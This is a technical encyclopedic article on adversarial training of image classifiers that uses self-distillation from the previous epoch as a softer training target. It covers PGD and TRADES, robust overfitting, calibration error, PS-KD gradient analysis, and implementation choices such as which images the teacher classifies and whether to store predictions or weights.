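# Self-distillation from the previous epoch in adversarial training

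## Adversarial training, overconfidence and distillation

Self-distillation from the previous epoch modifies adversarial training, the standard way to make an image classifier resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Ordinary adversarial training uses labels that assign all the probability to each image's correct class. Self-distillation blends each label with the network's own output from one epoch earlier, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. Researchers use it to counter two problems with adversarial training: the network becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies, and its resistance to attack declines late in training.

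### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Most work on images limits the largest change to any single number in the image (the ℓ∞ norm of the change) and writes ε for the limit. A colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and networks usually receive these numbers divided by 255. The usual limit, ε = 8/255, therefore lets an attack raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Some papers write this limit as 0.031 or 8. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so an attack can change 3,072 numbers independently in each image.

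Networks without special training fail badly under such attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A single-step attack cut that to 6.4%, though with a much looser limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their remedy was to train on the worst input the limit allows:

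$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the label. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

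$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same step size η. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from its original back to that limit (implementations also keep values between 0 and 1). Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, and later work often takes 10 steps of 2/255. Without the projection, ten such steps in one direction would move a value by 20/255, well past the limit.

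The training program then updates the weights as if the perturbed image were the training image, and computes a new perturbation each time the image comes up again. This procedure is PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily. Their wide network classified 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The second figure is its robust accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the perturbation limit.

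The label y appears in both formulas, once to guide the attack and once to train the weights. The two labels can differ, and the general algorithm in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a separate place to change each.

A widely used alternative to PGD-AT is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced. In the usual notation its loss for one image is

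$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Only the first term contains the label. The second draws together the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image, so the perturbed image never meets a one-hot label directly. The weight β (written 1/λ in the original) trades one kind of accuracy for the other: when Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack went from 49.1% to 56.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 88.6% to 84.9%.

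### Why confidence keeps rising

A classifier's last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $H(t,p) = -\sum_i t_i \log p_i$, where t is the target distribution and p is the network's predicted distribution. A one-hot label has probability 1 on the true class and 0 on all others, so the loss reduces to −log p for the true class. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the classification is already correct, but the loss is 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11, and raising it to 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.01, although the classification stays the same.

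The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - t_i$. With a one-hot target, this is zero only when the true class has probability exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. Training therefore keeps raising the true class's logit and lowering the others. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, connected this with the overconfidence they measured in large networks, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident.

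Whether confidence is too high is a question of calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rate, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. To compute it, one sorts the n test predictions into M bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

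$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.60 and are right 55% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. Because the formula uses absolute values, underconfidence raises the ECE as much as overconfidence of the same size. This matters for any method that lowers confidence on purpose.

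Not every large network is overconfident. Guo and colleagues measured architectures from 2017, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Adversarial training does, however, create the conditions that Guo and colleagues described. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran PGD-AT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, and both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images even under attack. Robust accuracy on test images is far lower, so a network that is as confident on attacked test images as on its training images will be badly overconfident.

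### Robust overfitting

A network can become overconfident without losing accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the test loss worsened late in training while the test error still improved, from 29% to 27%. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on the test set also worsens, an effect they named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

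It appeared on all four datasets they tried. The final figures below are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet row comes from further training of an already robust network, and its final value fluctuated by almost nine points. Robust accuracy with TRADES also fell, from 55.0% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images meanwhile rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would miss the decline.

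The decline usually starts when the learning rate is cut, but it can start without a cut. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues began with a learning rate ten times lower, it started before any cut. On CIFAR-10, smoother schedules did not prevent the decline, and they gave a lower peak.

Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy, worked best. Choosing that epoch on the test set would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. With a ResNet-18, a smaller network, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, against 53.3% for the epoch that scored best on the test set. Two common data augmentations, cutout (masking part of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels), reached 51.2% and 50.9% at the end of training. Only early stopping combined with additional unlabelled data did clearly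 better, at 59.8%.

Early stopping became the standard remedy because it requires almost no extra computation and removed much of the apparent advantage of later methods over PGD-AT. Under the 20-step attack used by Zhang and colleagues, an early-stopped PGD-AT network reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with the 56.6% they reported for TRADES. A new method therefore has to beat the best epoch of plain PGD-AT, since comparing only final epochs can make it look better than it is. If a method just stops the decline, its only benefit is that the last epoch becomes safe to use.

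Catastrophic overfitting is a separate failure in which a network trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. A stronger attack on the training images reveals it, but robust overfitting does not show up on those images because the network still classifies them accurately under the same attack that succeeds on test images. Researchers still dispute the cause of robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the network memorising one-hot labels that do not suit some adversarial examples.

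### Distillation and softer labels

One way to change the labels is distillation, a technique for compressing networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. They named the technique distillation and called the teacher's probabilities soft targets. Soft targets carry information that a one-hot label lacks. In their example, the teacher gives a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. The ratio of these two probabilities reflects something about how the teacher generalises. On MNIST, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on one-hot labels without regularisation made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's soft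 targets, it made 74.

A confident teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes can be too close to zero to affect the student. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at a temperature of T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 4. As T grows, all classes approach equal probability. The student trains at the teacher's temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed distillation as a defence in its own right, but stronger attacks later defeated it.

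In practice the student usually learns from the teacher and the true label together. At T = 1 this amounts to training on a single mixed target, as Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, point out. Let y be the one-hot label, q the teacher's prediction, p the student's and α the mixing weight, the teacher's share of the target. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so

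$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,H(q,p) = H\big((1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,q,\; p\big)$$

Label smoothing, an older technique, is the special case in which the teacher outputs the uniform distribution for every input. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The slope $p_i - t_i$ now reaches zero at finite logits, so the loss no longer drives confidence towards 1. But label smoothing softens every image's label equally, and the target for a blurred photograph of a cat gives "dog" the same probability as "truck". Its effect on calibration also varies. In Kim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, it reduced ECE from 10.0% to 3.4% on a ResNet-101 but only from 11.8% to 10.8% on a ResNet-18.

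A real teacher network supplies different soft targets for different images, but it has to be trained first. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student network itself, or an earlier or averaged state of it. Some versions still need a complete earlier training run. Born-Again Networks, for example, trains a network to the end and then uses it to teach a new network with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues avoided the extra run by taking the teacher from the run in progress.

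In adversarial training, self-distillation mixes the network's prediction from the previous epoch into the one-hot label. That prediction is always less certain than the label, so the mixture is a softer training target.

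## The loss function and the training loop

The simplest form of this training target comes from progressive self-knowledge distillation (PS-KD), which Kim and colleagues designed for networks that train on unperturbed images. Adding an attack changes only a few lines of code, but it raises new questions, such as which version of an image the teacher should classify.

### PS-KD on unperturbed images

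In epoch t, PS-KD trains the network on the target

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha_t)\,y + \alpha_t\,f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights at the end of the previous epoch. Any earlier state could serve as the teacher, and Kim and colleagues chose the most recent one because they expected its predictions to be the most useful. The current state cannot serve, because a prediction does not differ from itself and so gives no gradient.

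Predictions from the first few epochs are poor. The mixing weight therefore starts near zero and grows in a straight line:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_T\,\frac{t}{T}$$

T is the total number of epochs. The final value α_T is the only setting that PS-KD adds to ordinary training. With α_T = 0.8 and 300 epochs, the mixing weight is 0.08 at epoch 30, 0.4 at epoch 150 and 0.8 at the end.

Kim and colleagues chose 0.8 by holding out a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images and comparing values on a ResNet-18. They then trained on all the images and used the same value for four other architectures. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

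| Network | Error, one-hot | Error, label smoothing | Error, PS-KD | ECE, one-hot | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, PS-KD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 24.18 | 20.94 | 20.82 | 11.84 | 10.79 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.75 | 19.84 | 19.43 | 10.02 | 3.43 | 6.92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.05 | 19.80 | 18.73 | 7.34 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.65 | 17.60 | 17.28 | 4.17 | 22.14 | 9.15 |
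| PyramidNet | 16.80 | 17.82 | 15.49 | 8.04 | 3.46 | 1.83 |

PS-KD had the lowest error of the three on every network. But on ResNet-18 it beat label smoothing by only 0.12 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with three runs each. Nearly all the accuracy gain there came from softening the labels, and using the network's own predictions to do so mattered mainly for calibration. On PyramidNet, label smoothing raised the error and PS-KD lowered it.

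PS-KD did not always improve calibration. It raised the ECE of ResNeXt-29, the best calibrated of the five networks with one-hot labels, from 4.17% to 9.15%. When Kim and colleagues lowered α_T to 0.7, the ECE was 6.3%, still worse than with one-hot labels. Too much softening may be the cause. On ResNet-18, values of α_T above 0.8 kept reducing the error but made the network underconfident, which raised its ECE.

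The best α_T also depends on the dataset. In a small random search on ImageNet with a ResNet-152, Kim and colleagues got the best result with α_T = 0.3, which gave an error of 21.51% and an ECE of 1.85%, compared with 21.95% and 5.08% for one-hot labels. With α_T = 0.8, both were worse than without distillation, at 22.40% and 13.65%. One possible reason is that an epoch is much longer on ImageNet. Going through its 1.2 million training images takes about 2,300 weight updates at the search's batch size of 512, compared with about 390 for CIFAR-100 at a batch size of 128. Kim and colleagues suggest that predictions from half an epoch earlier might work better on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

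They also tested whether α needs to grow. On DenseNet-121, even a constant α of 0.1 gave a lower error than label smoothing of the same strength. Larger constant values up to 0.8 reduced the error further, and increasing α linearly to 0.8 gave the lowest error.

### The adversarial version

Putting the same target into PGD-AT gives the loss

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[H\big((1-\alpha_t)\,y+\alpha_t\,q,\;f_\theta(x')\big)\Big], \qquad q=f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)$$

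where x′ is the adversarial example that PGD finds against the current weights θ. In this version the teacher classifies the clean image, the student classifies the attacked one, and the attack uses the one-hot label. The only difference from PGD-AT is the target in the outer loss.

The first epoch has no teacher, so it is plain PGD-AT. Each later epoch runs as follows:

1. Copy the student's weights from the end of the previous epoch into a second network, the teacher, and freeze it. Set α_t = α_T t/T.
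2. Draw a batch of training images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
3. Start each image at a random point within the perturbation limit and run PGD against the student, using the one-hot labels, to obtain x′.
4. Run the teacher on the clean version of the same crops, without computing gradients, to obtain q.
5. Form the target (1−α_t)y + α_t q for each image.
6. Run the student on x′, compute the cross-entropy with this target and update the student's weights.
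7. After the last batch, measure robust accuracy on held-out images and keep the weights if they are the best so far.

One easy mistake is to compute gradients through the teacher's prediction q, which should be a fixed target. Another is to make the teacher a second reference to the student's weights instead of a copy, so that it changes with every update and is no longer a past state. The copy must also include the running averages that batch normalisation layers use at test time, which some programs save separately from the ordinary weights.

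The settings that Dong and colleagues used for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are a reasonable start for the remaining choices: a 10-step attack, stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005, a batch size of 128, and 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 that falls tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. α_T needs a new search because the best values for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet differ widely, and both come from training without attacks.

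If α grows linearly to 0.8 over 200 epochs, it reaches 0.4 at the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting usually begins, and 0.6 at the second. Dong and colleagues used a related penalty, based on a running average of past predictions, and raised its weight along a Gaussian curve. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), that penalty becomes active close to the first cut.

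With TRADES, the softer target can replace the label only in the first term, which applies to the clean image, so it affects the attacked image only indirectly. Dong and colleagues instead added an extra term to TRADES for their penalty on the attacked image.

### A KL penalty and a soft label give the same gradient

Some papers write distillation as a soft label, and others keep the one-hot loss and add a KL penalty that draws the student towards the teacher. The two look different, but they train the network in the same way if the teacher is fixed. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

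$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} = H(q,p) - H(q)$$

The second part, $H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, is the entropy of the teacher's prediction. It does not depend on the student, so its gradient is zero. For the first part, the softmax formula gives $\partial \log p_j/\partial z_i = \delta_{ij} - p_i$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\sum_j q_j\,(\delta_{ij}-p_i) = p_i - q_i$$

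which is also the gradient of the cross-entropy with q as the label. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove this for a student on adversarial examples and a fixed teacher on clean images. Adding the one-hot term gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = H\big((1-\alpha)y+\alpha q,\;p\big) - \alpha H(q)$$

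The two versions report different loss values, so their loss curves are not comparable, but every weight update is identical.

The equivalence holds only if both terms apply to the student's prediction on the same image. In adversarially robust distillation (ARD), an earlier method that uses a separately trained teacher, the one-hot term applies to the clean image and the KL term to the attacked one, so no single target reproduces the sum. A temperature other than 1 in the KL term also breaks the equivalence, because the two terms then use different softmax outputs. So does replacing the KL term with the squared-distance penalty that Dong and colleagues used, because its gradient is different.

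The order of the two arguments also matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) writes the distillation term with the student's prediction p first and the target q second. Under the usual definition, KL(p‖q) has the gradient $p_i\big(\log(p_i/q_i) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big)$ and is a different loss from KL(q‖p). The reversed order may follow the code, because PyTorch's KL function takes the student's log-probabilities first and the target second but computes KL(q‖p).

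Melis and colleagues also show that the loss on a soft label is smallest when the difference between each pair of the student's logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities. If the mixed target gives the true class a probability of 0.775 and the next class 0.15, the loss is smallest when their logits differ by log(0.775/0.15), or about 1.6.

### How the teacher changes the gradient

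The gradient on logit i is now $p_i - (1-\alpha)y_i - \alpha q_i$. Let γ be the probability of being wrong, that is, 1 minus the probability of the true class. It is $\gamma_{t-1}$ for the teacher and $\gamma_t$ for the student. On the true class's logit, the gradient is

$$(p_{\text{true}}-1) + \alpha\,(1-q_{\text{true}}) = -(\gamma_t - \alpha\,\gamma_{t-1})$$

A one-hot label gives $-\gamma_t$. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the teacher rescales the gradient:

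$$1-\alpha\,\frac{\gamma_{t-1}}{\gamma_t}$$

The factor depends on how much the prediction has improved since the previous epoch. If the prediction has not changed, the factor is 1 − α. If the probability of being wrong has halved, the factor is 1 − 2α, which is negative for any α above 0.5.

Suppose there are three classes, with the true class listed first. The teacher predicted (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), and the student now predicts (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). With α = 0.5 the target is (0.775, 0.15, 0.075), and with α = 0.2 it is (0.91, 0.06, 0.03).

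| Class | Teacher | Student | Gradient, one-hot | Gradient, α = 0.5 | Gradient, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.125 | −0.01 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.045 | 0 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so with the one-hot label it raises the true class's logit. With α = 0.5 it lowers that logit, because the student's probability for the true class, 0.90, is above the target's 0.775. The total probability on the wrong classes fell from 0.45 in the previous epoch to 0.10, a ratio of 4.5, so the gradient on the true class's logit is 1 − 0.5 × 4.5 = −1.25 times its one-hot value. With α = 0.2 this factor is 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.1, so training still raises the logit, but with a tenth of the one-hot gradient. The factor is zero at α = 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22, and training lowers the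 logit when α is larger.

If the true class of a harder image had a probability of 0.35 in the previous epoch and has 0.40 now, the probability of being wrong has fallen only from 0.65 to 0.60. The one-hot gradient on the true logit is −0.60. Self-distillation multiplies it by 0.46 at α = 0.5, giving −0.275, and by 0.78 at α = 0.2, giving −0.47. Training therefore still raises this logit at both settings.

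PS-KD gives more weight to hard examples, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but only relative to easy ones, because the factor shrinks the gradients for both images. The hard image's gradient is 6 times the easy image's with one-hot labels and 47 times with α = 0.2.

Their derivation uses the sum of the absolute gradients over all logits and needs two assumptions. One is that the network has improved on every training image, meaning that the true class's probability has not fallen and no wrong class's probability has risen. The other is that α is no larger than the smallest ratio $p_i/q_i$ among the wrong classes. In the three-class example, the ratios are 0.07/0.30 ≈ 0.23 and 0.03/0.15 = 0.20, so α = 0.2 just meets this condition and α = 0.5 does not.

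This condition becomes strict as α grows. At α = 0.8, each wrong class must keep at least 80% of the probability it had an epoch earlier, which on CIFAR-100 means 99 conditions for every image. Kim and colleagues argue that predictions change less from epoch to epoch as training proceeds, so they raise α gradually. This is plausible for the average image after the learning rate has fallen, but individual predictions still fluctuate, especially when each epoch uses a new crop. As evidence, they followed 100 images that the network had classified correctly in fewer than 50 of the 300 epochs. On these images, PS-KD produced less confident wrong answers than the other methods they compared. This fits their explanation, but a softer target could reduce this confidence without any reweighting.

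Where the condition fails, as in the example with α = 0.5, the teacher reverses the direction of training on some logits rather than only reweighting examples. This counters a rapid rise in confidence, whether or not the new confidence is justified. A prediction that stays at 0.99 for two epochs has a factor of 1 − α and continues to rise, so the softening fades over many epochs and sets no lasting ceiling on confidence.

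Adversarial training also breaks the assumption that the student's prediction is better than the teacher's. If the teacher classifies the clean image and the student classifies the attacked one, the student will usually be less certain. The factor then lies between 1 − α and 1, and training still raises the true class's logit.

### Which image the teacher classifies

The teacher can classify the clean image, the adversarial example from the previous epoch or the current adversarial example, and the choice affects how soft the target is. Suppose the student gives the true class 0.45 on an attacked image, and α is 0.5. A teacher that gives that class 0.85 on the clean image sets a target of 0.925. If the same teacher gives it 0.40 on the attacked image, the target is 0.70. The gradient on the true logit is −0.475 in the first case and −0.25 in the second, compared with −0.55 for a one-hot label.

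Published methods differ in which images they give the teacher. Dong and colleagues record the teacher's predictions on clean images, as does *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), which uses a teacher with averaged weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead computes its loss by running the current adversarial example through both the teacher and the student.

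Melis and colleagues compared giving the teacher clean images with giving it the current adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. With clean images, the student reached 53.69% clean accuracy and 36.69% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. With adversarial examples, it reached 51.79% and 35.84%. The AutoAttack figure varied by only about 0.07 points across three runs of the clean version with different random seeds, so the gap is probably real. It may not carry over to a previous-epoch teacher, because their teacher had already finished training, the attack had a single step, and half of the training loss was a certified bound, a term that makes it possible to prove robustness.

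The student's input matters far more than the teacher's. In another test, the student learned only from a robust teacher's predictions, without one-hot labels or certified bounds. When both networks received clean images, the student reached 81.32% clean accuracy but only 0.52% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. When the student received adversarial examples and the teacher still received clean images, the student's AutoAttack accuracy rose to 41.64%. A teacher that receives clean images can therefore still train a robust student, as long as the student trains on adversarial examples.

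Another drawback of using the current adversarial example is that an attack on the student can also fool the teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that a separately trained teacher classifies most, but not all, such images correctly. A previous-epoch teacher differs from the student by only one epoch of updates, so attacks probably transfer to it more easily.

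The target can still favor the true class when the teacher misclassifies an example. A wrong class gets a larger share of the target than the true class only if the teacher's probability for the wrong class is more than (1−α)/α higher than its probability for the true class. This cannot happen when α is at or below 0.5. With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, so if the teacher gives 0.30 to the true class and 0.60 to a wrong one, their shares of the target are 0.44 and 0.48. Increasing α linearly to 0.8 keeps it at or below 0.5 for the first five-eighths of training, when the teacher's mistakes are most common.

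*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* deals with the problem by adjusting the mixing weight for each image. Its algorithm subtracts the gap between the teacher's probabilities for its top class and the true class from the weight, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the example, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the target becomes 0.65 for the true class and 0.30 for the wrong one. The same adjustment would work with a previous-epoch teacher.

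Computing the target on the previous epoch's adversarial example requires the least extra computation, because the training step has already computed the network's prediction on it. That prediction is also softer than one on the clean image. But the example was perturbed to attack older weights, so the student now receives a different image from the one used to compute the target.

### Which loss the attack maximises

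The inner attack can maximise either the loss on the one-hot label, as in the loop above, or the full training loss, including the teacher's term. Dong and colleagues include their penalty in the maximisation. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) describes two other methods, both with a separately trained teacher. RSLAD constructs the attack using the teacher's soft labels, and AdaAD uses the differences between the teacher's and the student's predictions.

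A soft label can cause a gradient attack to make the student more confident in the right answer. In the three-class example with α = 0.5, the gradient on the true logit is +0.125, so an attack that follows the gradient to increase the loss would start by raising that logit. The loss also rises towards misclassification, and eventually rises faster there, but an attack that follows the local slope may never turn round. The problem arises whenever the student is more confident than the target, which is most likely at the start of the attack, when the image is still almost clean. With a one-hot label, the gradient on the true logit is never positive.

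Using soft labels in the attack seems to have a limited effect in practice. In the tests without certified bounds by Melis and colleagues, RSLAD reached 42.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 41.64% for the version whose attack did not use soft labels. At ε = 2/255, RSLAD scored slightly lower, with 73.32% against 73.62%. RSLAD also adds a loss on clean images, so the comparison does not isolate the attack. Using the one-hot label in the attack is simpler and keeps the attack the same as in the PGD-AT baseline, so any difference in the results comes from the training target.

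If the teacher classifies the clean image, the KL and soft-label forms give the same attack and the same weight updates, because the entropy term stays constant as the attack perturbs the image. If the teacher classifies the current adversarial example and the attack takes gradients through the teacher, the entropy term changes and the two forms produce different attacks.

### Storing predictions or weights

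Kim and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the teacher's predictions. A program can keep a copy of the previous epoch's network and run it during training, or it can save every prediction in one epoch and read it back in the next. They kept the network for ImageNet and for machine translation, where storing a probability for every vocabulary word at every position in the text would take too much space.

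Saving the previous epoch's predictions takes less space than saving a copy of the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but more on ImageNet. The predictions need one number per image and class. At 4 bytes per number, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 need 50,000 × 10 × 4 bytes, or 2 MB. CIFAR-100 needs 20 MB, and ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, needs 4.8 GB. The size of a network copy does not depend on the number of images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and takes about 45 MB, and a ResNet-152 has about 60 million and takes about 240 MB. Running the copy as a teacher needs little further memory, because it computes no gradients and can discard its intermediate results as it goes.

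To estimate the extra time a teacher adds, let F be the time for a forward pass and T the time for a forward and a backward pass together. Melis and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M+1)T per batch, and a teacher adds F. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so T is about 3F. With 10 attack steps, PGD-AT takes about 33F, so the teacher adds about 3%. With a single-step attack, training takes about 6F, so the teacher adds about 17%. The true shares are slightly higher because attack steps do not need gradients for the weights.

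| Teacher's input | What to keep | Extra cost per batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | Predictions or weights | One forward pass |
| Previous epoch's adversarial example | Predictions | None |
| Current adversarial example | Weights | One forward pass |

Saving the student's predictions on clean images requires an extra forward pass in PGD-AT, because the student otherwise classifies only attacked images during the weight update. TRADES already runs the student on clean images, so it needs no extra pass.

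The teacher's age also depends on how the program stores it. Weights saved at the end of the previous epoch are between 0 and 1 epoch old when the program uses them, and half an epoch old on average. Saved predictions come from different moments during the previous epoch. If the program reshuffles the images every epoch, a prediction can be almost new or almost two epochs old when used, and the average age is one epoch, twice that of saved weights. This difference could matter on large datasets, given Kim and colleagues' concern about outdated predictions on ImageNet.

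Random crops and flips cause a more obvious mismatch. In the usual procedure for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the program pads each side of the image by 4 pixels, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and mirrors it half the time. This allows 9 × 9 positions and 2 orientations, or 162 versions of each image. A saved prediction matches the current version once in 162 times on average, or about once per image in a 200-epoch run. In the other epochs, the target comes from a view that may be mirrored or shifted by up to 8 pixels in each direction. One-hot labels avoid this problem because every version of an image has the same label.

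The mismatch is probably small for crops that leave the object in view, but it grows with stronger augmentation. Cutout and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, create a new image every time, so a prediction saved for the original does not describe it. Kim and colleagues avoided the conflict by randomly applying either PS-KD or the augmentation to each image. On PyramidNet, combining PS-KD with cutout in this way reduced the error from 16.05% to 14.82%.

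Keeping a copy of the previous epoch's network removes the mismatch, because the copy can classify the exact crop that the student receives. This adds about 3% to the computation of PGD-AT with a 10-step attack, so it is the better default for a first implementation. Saved predictions are worth considering when GPU memory is short or when training uses a single-step attack, since the extra pass then adds proportionally more computation.

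## Why softer targets might improve robustness

Researchers have several explanations for why softer targets help in adversarial training. One-hot labels may be wrong for perturbed images, make the network harmfully overconfident, or lead it to discard features that several classes share. Most of the evidence comes from studies of label smoothing or fully trained teachers, so it applies to a previous-epoch teacher only by analogy.

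### One-hot labels may not fit perturbed images

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. Dong and colleagues argue that this label can be unsuitable for the perturbed image even when it is correct for the original. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can push them up to or across it, where a fully certain label is no longer justified. A large network can fit such labels anyway. When Dong and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one, a network trained with TRADES still reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images, although PGD-AT did not converge. They hypothesise that the network memorises the hard images late in training and that this reduces robustness on test images.

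They tested the hypothesis in two ways. If perturbation makes the labels unsuitable, a smaller perturbation limit should do less harm, and PGD-AT with a small ε showed no robust overfitting. They also trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means the networks put about 92.5% of image pairs in the same order. Networks with different architectures gave a similar result.

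Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit others. A smaller ε makes the whole training task easier, so any explanation based on difficulty predicts less overfitting. The agreement between rankings shows that difficulty depends mainly on the images and not on chance in training. It does not show that the hard images have unsuitable labels, since blurred or unusual photographs would be hard for every network.

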